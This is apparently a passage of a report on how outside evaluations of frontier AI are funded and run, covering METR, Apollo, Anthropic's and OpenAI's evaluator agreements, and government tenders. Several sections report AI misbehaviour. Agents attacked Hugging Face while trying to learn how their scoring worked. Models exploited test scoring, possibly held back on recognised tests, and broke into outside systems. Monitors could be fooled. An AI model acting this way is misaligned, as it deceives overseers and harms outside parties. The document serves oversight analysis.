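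The writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed accusation, which Protos reported without verifying. He claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund METR through Moskovitz's philanthropy. The argument has three links, and the evidence for them varies:

| Alleged link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit | Forbes reported it, and Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in their foundation |
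| The shares help to fund Coefficient Giving | Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving supports METR | METR's public list doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete |

The latest tax filing by Good Ventures, the foundation that Bass names, reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories, so Anthropic would not appear by name even if the foundation held its shares. METR's list also doesn't show who originally gave the money that arrives through a fund such as Longview's. The public record establishes that a major donor in this field has a stake in Anthropic, but not that money from the stake reached METR.

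If it did, the donor would have a large financial interest in Anthropic. Forbes estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, and 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a damaging report lowered that valuation by 1%, a holding of that size would lose about $77 million, more than all of METR's commitments over six months. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and a foundation that cares about AI safety might welcome an honest report that cost it money. But METR could be reluctant to anger such a donor even if no one asked it to soften a finding.

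METR's published work gives no clear sign of favouring Anthropic. METR reported that one researcher could fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, and it published its findings on the company's rapid progress in the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The second example is weaker evidence of impartiality because, as Leicht argued about evaluations in general, evidence that a developer's models are powerful can be good publicity. Investors might like to hear that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast.

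The personal ties are better documented than the financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Xataka notes that Joe Benton joined METR from Anthropic. Protos quotes a commenter noting that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

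These ties are partly a result of the shortage of staff. Barnes wrote in the appeal that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the leading developers, and many such people will have friends or former colleagues there. Hiring only people without connections to developers would make posts even harder to fill. METR could instead keep staff out of evaluations of companies where they have close ties. That would restrict hiring less, but on a team of six it might leave too few people to do the work.

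Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A government bank examiner doesn't need the bank's permission to stay. The same objection would apply to an evaluator with no social ties and unobjectionable donors.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence in a public letter in September. Frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and it should not accept any reward that depends on its findings. METR appears to meet these conditions. But the conditions cover an evaluator's dealings with developers, not its donors' investments, so they would not resolve the argument over Moskovitz's shares.

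### What governments buy

Governments could relieve evaluators of some of these problems by funding work on loss of control. It isn't clear how Britain's AISI divides its budget between misuse and loss of control. Two of the four priorities it listed in 2024 (misuse and safeguards) fall under misuse as defined here, and one (autonomous systems) falls under loss of control, but the teams assigned to each priority may differ greatly in size.

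AISI chose which risks to work on by looking for those with the greatest potential for harm, for areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and for work that would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. Government expertise is a reason to choose weapons and cyberattacks, because states have long studied the people who might attempt them and hold secret information about how they might do it. Avoiding duplication would mean choosing whatever clients and donors neglect. By that test, AISI might reasonably have taken on autonomy and scheming because the market was too small, or left them to METR and Apollo, which were already doing the work.

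AISI buys both misuse testing and loss-of-control evaluation. Two pages on the procurement website Stotles, *AI Safety Institute* and *AISI ChemBio*, concern the benchmarking of language models in biology and chemistry. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records a contract for a research partner that AISI signed in July 2025. Judging by its title, this contract covers both misuse and loss of control, so even a complete list of AISI's spending might not separate the two. AISI received 18 bids for it, which suggests that plenty of organisations will do such work when a government pays. AISI has also supported METR, and AISI staff have worked on methods that stop models from recognising tests.

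In the United States, the visible examples are about misuse. SecureBio (2026) reports that it won a major contract from CAISI for biological threat evaluations. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, drafted guidance in 2024 on managing the risk of misuse, and METR sent the institute suggestions about safeguards and how to draw out a model's full capabilities. These two examples are consistent with a preference for work on misuse, but are too few to show how CAISI spends its budget.

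The European Union has set aside money specifically for work on loss of control. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender from the AI Office, divided into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The contractors' work includes running workshops to model each risk and developing evaluations. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, links this work to the AI Office's legal powers. The office can evaluate a model to investigate risks across the Union, and the European Commission can then ask the model's provider to reduce the risks or restrict the model's availability. The findings of an evaluator working for the AI Office could therefore have legal force behind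 them, which METR's findings at Anthropic lack.

The winners of some lots are public. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI will lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with partners including SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI. The consultancy Technopolis works on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). METR is probably involved in the loss-of-control lot, since it describes its contract with the AI Office as technical assistance with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. But METR doesn't name the tender, and it may be one member of a larger group.

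| Government body | What it has funded or put out to tender | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Benchmarking in biology and chemistry | Misuse |
| AISI | A research partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities | Both |
| AISI | Support for METR | Loss of control |
| CAISI | Biological evaluations by SecureBio | Misuse |
| European AI Office | Weapons and cyber offence lots | Misuse |
| European AI Office | Loss-of-control lot | Loss of control |
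| European AI Office | Manipulation lot | Either, depending on whether a person directs the model |
| European AI Office | Sociotechnical lot | Mostly neither |

Misuse appears in the table more often than loss of control, as one would expect from governments that think in terms of attackers. But governments also pay for loss-of-control evaluation, so their spending doesn't fully match the market's pattern, though the sums may be small. If the AI Office divided its tender equally among the lots, each would receive about €1.5 million, enough to employ roughly three people for a year at METR's highest advertised salary.

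Public spending on misuse testing can also correct a market failure. A developer would bear little of the harm from a biological weapon, so a government that pays SecureBio for biological evaluations is paying for tests that developers have too little incentive to fund. Public money would add less if it paid for tests that companies already buy to protect themselves, such as attempts to extract customer records from a chatbot. None of the purchases in the table is obviously for tests of that kind.

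Governments may still be spending too little to do what they have promised. Founders Pledge says that the European AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards and that nonprofits have stepped in to help, though it made this claim while raising money for that work. Founders Pledge's $500,000 grant to FAR.AI pays for evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's consortium on manipulation, so private donors are covering part of the cost of enforcing the law.

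## AI developers as buyers of loss-of-control evaluation

AI developers, as well as donors and governments, support loss-of-control evaluation. During 2026, Apollo Research became a company because it saw a growing market for its work, Anthropic agreed to pay for evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI invited four outside organisations to study how its models misbehave. These events are the strongest evidence against the common claim, although they show more clearly that developers want this work than that they pay for it.

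### Apollo's change into a company

In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. It had previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. Apollo said it was making the change because it had seen "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, expected the demand to continue, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale.

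Apollo specialises in scheming, which developers seem to have little commercial reason to test for, so growing demand for its evaluations would be good evidence against the claim. But Apollo was announcing an investment at the time, which gave it a reason to describe its market favourably, and it didn't say how many clients it had or what they paid.

Apollo raised a seed round, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products that make AI agents safer, and it set up a separate team for them. It started with tools for observing and controlling coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, and its website now offers one called Watcher. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted, but monitoring is easier to sell to businesses than research on scheming, so their interest is weak evidence of whether evaluation is profitable.

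An evaluator can sell loss-of-control evaluations to developers and still lose money on every one. If it charges a developer $1 million for a scheming evaluation that costs $1.5 million to run, the other $500,000 has to come from elsewhere, such as a grant or profits from a monitoring product.

Apollo expected philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research, so fees evidently did not cover everything it wanted to do. The product probably wasn't making up the difference in January, because a company that has just raised seed money for a product usually spends more on it than it earns. Product income might fund the evaluations later, or the evaluations might already pay for themselves while grants fund research that no client ordered. Apollo gave no separate accounts that would show which is true.

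Philanthropy also helped create what the investors bought into. The new company had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted from the old nonprofit, then bought it at that price. The nonprofit's remaining money must still go to its mission, and Apollo suggested spending it on the science of scheming, among other things. Apollo may turn out to have needed grants mainly to get started, rather than to keep operating.

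Investors could push Apollo towards whatever sells best. To guard against this, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took that seat. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve two seats for such directors. They would hold a third of the board either way, so the other directors could outvote them. Harmony Intelligence appears to have abandoned evaluation as its main business, but there is little sign so far of Apollo doing the same. In May, Apollo was hiring for both monitoring and the science of scheming.

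### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer paying. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and pledged to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, according to the newsletter thezvi. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators, but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

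Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its partner. The Straits Times reported that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

The announced $2 billion can't be counted as spending on loss-of-control evaluation, because red teaming can test misuse filters or look for deception by the model, and the sum doesn't separate the two. Accenture's half is its own investment, not a client's payment. A consultancy that invests in a new line of work usually hopes to sell it to other clients later, so that half mostly reflects how Accenture expects the market to develop. Both halves are expected amounts, which the companies could revise.

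Even a small part of Anthropic's half would be a lot of money in this field. Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year. If a tenth of that went to loss-of-control evaluation, the $20 million a year would be more than enough to pay 35 METR employees the highest salary METR advertises. Half would be $100 million a year, more than the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months. But if Faculty spent nearly all its time attacking misuse filters, the agreement would support the common claim.

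The agreement might also relieve the staff shortage better than more donations to METR. METR has more money than it can quickly spend on hiring researchers, whereas Accenture can move people from other work and train them. However, consultants new to the field may miss things that experienced researchers would catch. When Anthropic announced the agreement, it was also still discussing a role for METR, which METR would pay for itself.

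### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

All four agreements concern alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) or measures for catching a misaligned model. None is mainly about malicious users. The table combines OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes, with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

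| Evaluator | Question | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI detect it? | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not found | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not found |
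| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models during training? | Not found | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses |

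Apollo will examine its four claims about subversion in two stages and publish a report on each stage. The first report will cover the incentives that training gave the models, and the second will cover evaluations, use inside OpenAI and the detection of subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

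OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second test of OpenAI's monitors, which would be broader than the one METR and Redwood Research reported in October. They had not settled its scope by the time of OpenAI's announcement.

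Transluce will mostly assess how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. For example, if OpenAI tested for deception only in short conversations, a good result would be weak evidence about a model that works alone for days, and Transluce could point this out without running a new test. It can also run some of its own evaluations. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will see results that the public won't.

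Goodfire's work is harder to call outside evaluation. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. The work could still reduce the risk of losing control of a model. It also has a commercial appeal that most loss-of-control evaluation lacks, because it is meant to find faults while the developer can still correct them.

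### Who pays the four evaluators

Transluce says that neither it nor its employees are accepting payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors presumably pay for its team. People outside OpenAI therefore cover the salaries for at least two of the four assessments.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. Apollo generally asks clients to pay market value, so a fee is likely. According to a secondhand summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI has said that it compensates outside assessors with either funding or subsidised computing. Goodfire sells a platform that its researchers will use at OpenAI, so it seems likely to have a commercial contract. But OpenAI gives Transluce subsidised computing, which shows that an assessor can work inside the company without receiving a fee.

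Cost can't explain why OpenAI paid no fees. At METR's highest advertised salary, Apollo's team would cost about $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI, over the four months, before computing and overheads. The agreements show that OpenAI will accept a loss-of-control evaluation at someone else's expense, though not that it would refuse to pay, since METR, at least, would have turned the money down. A developer that can count on donors has less reason to budget for evaluation itself.

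### Narrower access than OpenAI promised

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' internal messages about their work.

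Even Apollo, which can talk to staff, must do so under restrictions. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved for these discussions contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who had noticed a problem and feared the company's reaction would probably stay silent. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

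Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and can approve who serves on some of their teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly, with nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

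Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised the access, and says nobody had a good answer. The three may resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

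OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A company has good reason to start cautiously with outsiders who could take secrets to a rival. But Anthropic gave METR's team employee-level access in October without waiting for standards, so the lack of standards doesn't fully explain OpenAI's limits.

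The limits may prevent Apollo from answering its question. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo might find a harmful incentive in that part but could not rule out others in the rest of the training. The complaint suggests that Apollo's right to describe the limits has some value, since Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly while the pilot was still under way.

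None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, though thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. Developers have the least reason to pay for findings of broken commitments, which bring them mostly bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas finding a fault in a training run or a monitor gives them technical help.

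### What payment buys

The researchers' open letter on evaluators' independence is compatible with a fixed fee but excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a group within Accenture devoted to Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

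Apollo could develop a similar conflict. It said in January that it would first offer its monitoring product to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those companies are also its evaluation clients. Its rules against grants and investments from organisations it evaluates do not obviously cover product sales. Apollo is judging whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect subversive reasoning, and a poor result could help Apollo sell its own monitoring product. Apollo might therefore be too harsh on a client's monitors, or too lenient in order to keep the client.

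A fixed fee can also influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. If Anthropic's whole share of the investment went to Accenture, losing the work would cost Accenture at least $200 million a year, while METR would lose no income if Anthropic turned it away. Accenture has many other clients and could survive this, but the managers responsible for the Anthropic contract might still have a lot to lose.

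Developers can also influence evaluators they do not pay, because they control access. On 5 October, a few weeks after endorsing editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

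Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides learn to work together. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic will have more control over reports it pays for than over METR's, which it doesn't pay for. The reason could be Faculty's inexperience rather than the money, and Anthropic could drop the approval requirement later. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

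METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that the need for access can influence an evaluator even when it takes no fee. The two groups said that they stood by their findings and that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Replacing developers' fees with donations would not have removed that worry.

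Under a proposal now being discussed, developers would bar individual evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluation organization would then need a separate team for each developer, and someone would have to pay those teams between engagements.

### Whether the demand will last

Developers were interested in loss-of-control evaluation well before the incidents of summer 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and subversion of oversight, as well as biology and cyberattacks. In January 2026, Apollo reported that its market was growing. In February and March, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR took no payment, so this is evidence that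 developers cooperated with the evaluation, not that they paid for it.

The larger commitments came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and politics played some part in them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. In the statement it quotes, OpenAI said only that the assessments also supported its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. thezvi credits OpenAI with acting when nobody was forcing it to. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company may volunteer for scrutiny hoping to avoid compulsory rules.

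California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can't have prompted OpenAI's talks with evaluators, which were already under way by early October. But if the suit makes OpenAI liable for what its agents do, testing for such behaviour will be worth more to the company, even in years when that behaviour isn't in the news.

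Demand that begins with an incident can also last because the developer learns from the incident. A company whose agents have attacked an outsider should raise its estimate of the chance that a test will find a fault, and keep it higher until better training or controls justify lowering it. Spending should therefore fall only gradually if the company is thinking about risk, but it could fall as soon as public attention moves elsewhere if the company is thinking mainly about its reputation.

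The length of the agreements is mixed evidence. Anthropic's plan runs for five years, which is long for a response to short-term bad publicity, but Anthropic also said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, so it doesn't see itself as a permanent buyer. OpenAI's agreements are much shorter where their length is known. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. They have not finalised the terms, and OpenAI has not said it will pay for the assessment.

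## Which risks outside evaluators cover

OpenAI's recent system cards name outside evaluators for scheming as well as for cyberattacks and biology. If money alone decided which risks outsiders examine, there would be a cleaner division, with many outside tests of filters and hacking skills and few of autonomy or scheming. Outside coverage is thinnest for AI R&D, where an evaluator may need a developer's confidential material.

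### A map of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the broadest count. It identifies who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces that evaluator's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, or about 353. The other 166 or so average just over two per card.

Developers tend to use the same few outside evaluators, some of which receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the visible funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched at random. If one large funder overlooks a risk, several evaluators may therefore not examine it.

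The study's summary doesn't break these figures down by risk, and the overall 68% could result from very different splits. If half the evaluations concerned misuse and half loss of control, developers might have done 50% of the first and 86% of the second, or the reverse, or 68% of both. A list of an evaluator's funders also doesn't always show who paid for a particular test. Apollo, for example, has received both grants and fees, so its list wouldn't show which funders paid for its work on a given model.

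### Outside evaluators by risk

OpenAI's recent system cards are more informative, because several of their section headings name an outside evaluator. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and on thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The entries for Anthropic and Google rely on announcements by the companies and their evaluators, including Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An outsider may still have tested for a risk marked "None found".

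| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Payer, where known | Access or time, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | AISI, Gray Swan, unnamed jailbreak testers | Accenture | None found | British government (AISI); Anthropic (Accenture) | Unknown |
| Cyber | AISI, Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | British government (AISI); Google and OpenAI, according to Irregular's co-founder | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off |
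| Biology | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | SecureBio | None found | Unknown | SecureBio had nearly three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Autonomy | METR | METR | METR | METR's donors | Raw reasoning from all three; employee-like access at Anthropic |
| AI R&D | METR | METR | None found | METR's donors | Benchmark scores from OpenAI; 11 weeks of internal data from Anthropic |
| Scheming | AISI, Apollo, METR | METR | METR | British government (AISI); METR's donors; Apollo's payer unknown | Raw reasoning for METR |

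Donors and the British government pay for most of the work in the three loss-of-control rows, though Apollo may be an exception. In the misuse rows, developers and the British government each pay for some of the work, and who pays for the biology work is unknown. This fits the claim that loss-of-control evaluation relies more on philanthropy and government, but not the claim that outside evaluators therefore avoid it.

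The payer column has many gaps because few evaluators publish a list of clients. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself, "unlike its private evaluations conducted for AI labs", which implies that the labs pay for the private ones. Epoch AI publishes its engagements but says it may leave out those worth less than $30,000. Its list includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and a software engineering benchmark for METR. Epoch mostly measures models' capabilities, so its work for Google is not evidence that Google bought a safety test.

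Google has the most gaps in the table. Business Standard describes Google's automated safety tests and attacks by specialist teams, but most of the testing it reports at all three companies is internal. METR can use the same donations to study either Google or Anthropic, so a shortage of donations would not explain why the table lists fewer outside evaluators for Google. Google may give outside evaluators less access, or publish less about them.

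Only one outside evaluator covers AI R&D risk, although the risk is no longer remote. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. thezvi lists five tests behind that judgement and mentions no outside evaluator for them, although he names several for biology and cyberattacks. He skips material he considers routine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section of additional assessments for self-improvement, so an outsider may have contributed. But in one of the five tests, the model diagnoses failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs, and in another it writes a fast program for an OpenAI chip. An outsider would need OpenAI's permission to run either test.

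### What a count of tests leaves out

In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives five sections to outside testing:

| Evaluator | Subject | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Alignment | Loss of control |
| AISI | Monitorability (how well overseers can tell what a model is doing, especially from its written reasoning) | Loss of control |
| Apollo | Sandbagging | Loss of control |
| Unnamed outside testers | Jailbreaks | Misuse |
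| AISI | Safeguards | Misuse |

The count is three for loss of control and two for misuse. It may miss outside tests of biology and hacking that appear within longer chapters without their own headings, and it gives equal weight to a short experiment and months of work. It is therefore weak evidence that outsiders neglect misuse, which is the opposite of the common claim.

Even a long chapter on loss of control may contain little outside work. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card runs from page 20 to page 43, and Apollo's part takes up less than one page at the end. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since a short summary can describe a long investigation. Counting evaluations is crude too, because an outside jailbreak test could count the same as OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks that would work on many different requests to GPT-5.6. That search used more than 700,000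 hours of computing, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is about as much as running 80 such chips continuously for a year.

The same problem could affect the 68% figure in the funding map. If developers had done the same work but reported their own tests in pairs, halving the count, their share would have fallen to about 52%.

Dates and access conditions say more than a count. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives both:

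| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions close to the planned release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading biosecurity screening, such as the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. With its outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in only one layer of protection. SecureBio had four days to produce its first findings and one week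 to check the updated versions after they arrived. With access only four days before the release, it might have found the same fault but would have had no time to test the repair.

Tests of the same risk can also disagree. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. In cyber, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators may have measured different skills. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. If he is right, several evaluators could underestimate the model's abilities for the same reason, and another similar test would do little to correct this.

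The type of test also matters. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessment as mostly tests of what models can do, with little examination of the developer's security, controls and management. Loss of control depends on all of these, and on what the model tends to do. Ten capability tests would be an impressive number but could still leave most of the danger unexamined.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much work one capability test can involve. AISI built Zero Energy, a mock company network whose design had passed a security review. Most exercises of this kind contain a planted weakness, but this one did not, so the models had to find a real route in without human help. Both models solved it. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not that a member of the public could have used them this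 way.

### Why an evaluator's name may be missing

A developer can hire an outside evaluator without disclosing who it is. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reproduces a questionnaire that let developers say they had commissioned outside tests but preferred not to name the testers. OpenAI named the British and American AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It said it reported their findings in system cards only "where possible and relevant", so a card might omit a test that took place.

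In other cases the test never happened, for reasons that more money might not fix. The developer may have refused access, as OpenAI did in part when it agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. The evaluator may not have had enough staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluators as short of money, capacity and information, and as facing extremely short deadlines. An evaluator given a week for a month's work has to drop some tests, and an investigation of scheming is harder to shorten than a repeat of known jailbreaks.

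Sometimes no good test exists. METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science. A donor could pay for research into better methods, but that research wouldn't produce a reliable result in time for the next release.

Lack of money does not clearly explain any of the gaps in the table. It is most likely to hold back small evaluators without a large donor, who are also the least likely to appear in a system card. Weak demand could limit coverage indirectly. Apollo Research observes that detecting scheming is not core to a developer's product and doesn't set the developer apart from competitors, so a developer may never start negotiating access with an evaluator.

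### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

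Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this in time, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development and the damage was done before the model was finished. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo concludes that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's during development.

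The point about timing is sound, but tests of a finished model had given some warning. In June, METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting the way its tests were scored, and the agents in July also sought information about how they would be scored. On 9 July, two days before the attack began, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. These results could not predict an attack on a particular company, but they gave OpenAI a reason to check how well it had isolated agents during hacking tests.

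An outsider could not judge the quality of that isolation from the model alone. A model with the same tendencies is much less dangerous in a sealed system than in one with a route to the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Inspecting the test environment before the evaluation might have prevented the attack, but outsiders usually had no way to do so.

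Employee-level access would not have guaranteed success either. OpenAI's employees had it, and they neither prevented the attack nor immediately recognised that their agents were responsible. With a team of six and many experiments running at once, embedded evaluators would have needed luck or a good alert system to examine the right test at the right time. Apollo has therefore made a strong case that testing only the final version is inadequate, but a weaker one that embedded evaluators would have caught this attack.

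More money for conventional tests before release would probably not have changed the outcome, but OpenAI did spend more on its own controls afterwards. The Astra card describes stricter isolation, monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. The monitors alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI also added similar monitoring to the public service, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This supports the argument that developers will pay to control their own agents once a failure has harmed them, although most of that spending goes to internal work rather than outside evaluators.

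### Loss-of-control evidence from commercial testers

Irregular's clients pay it to test for misuse risk by measuring how well a model can hack. Constantin reported that models from four developers, including Google and Meta, broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests. The developers therefore also received loss-of-control evidence they had not set out to buy, which was that a model might attack a computer outside the exercise.

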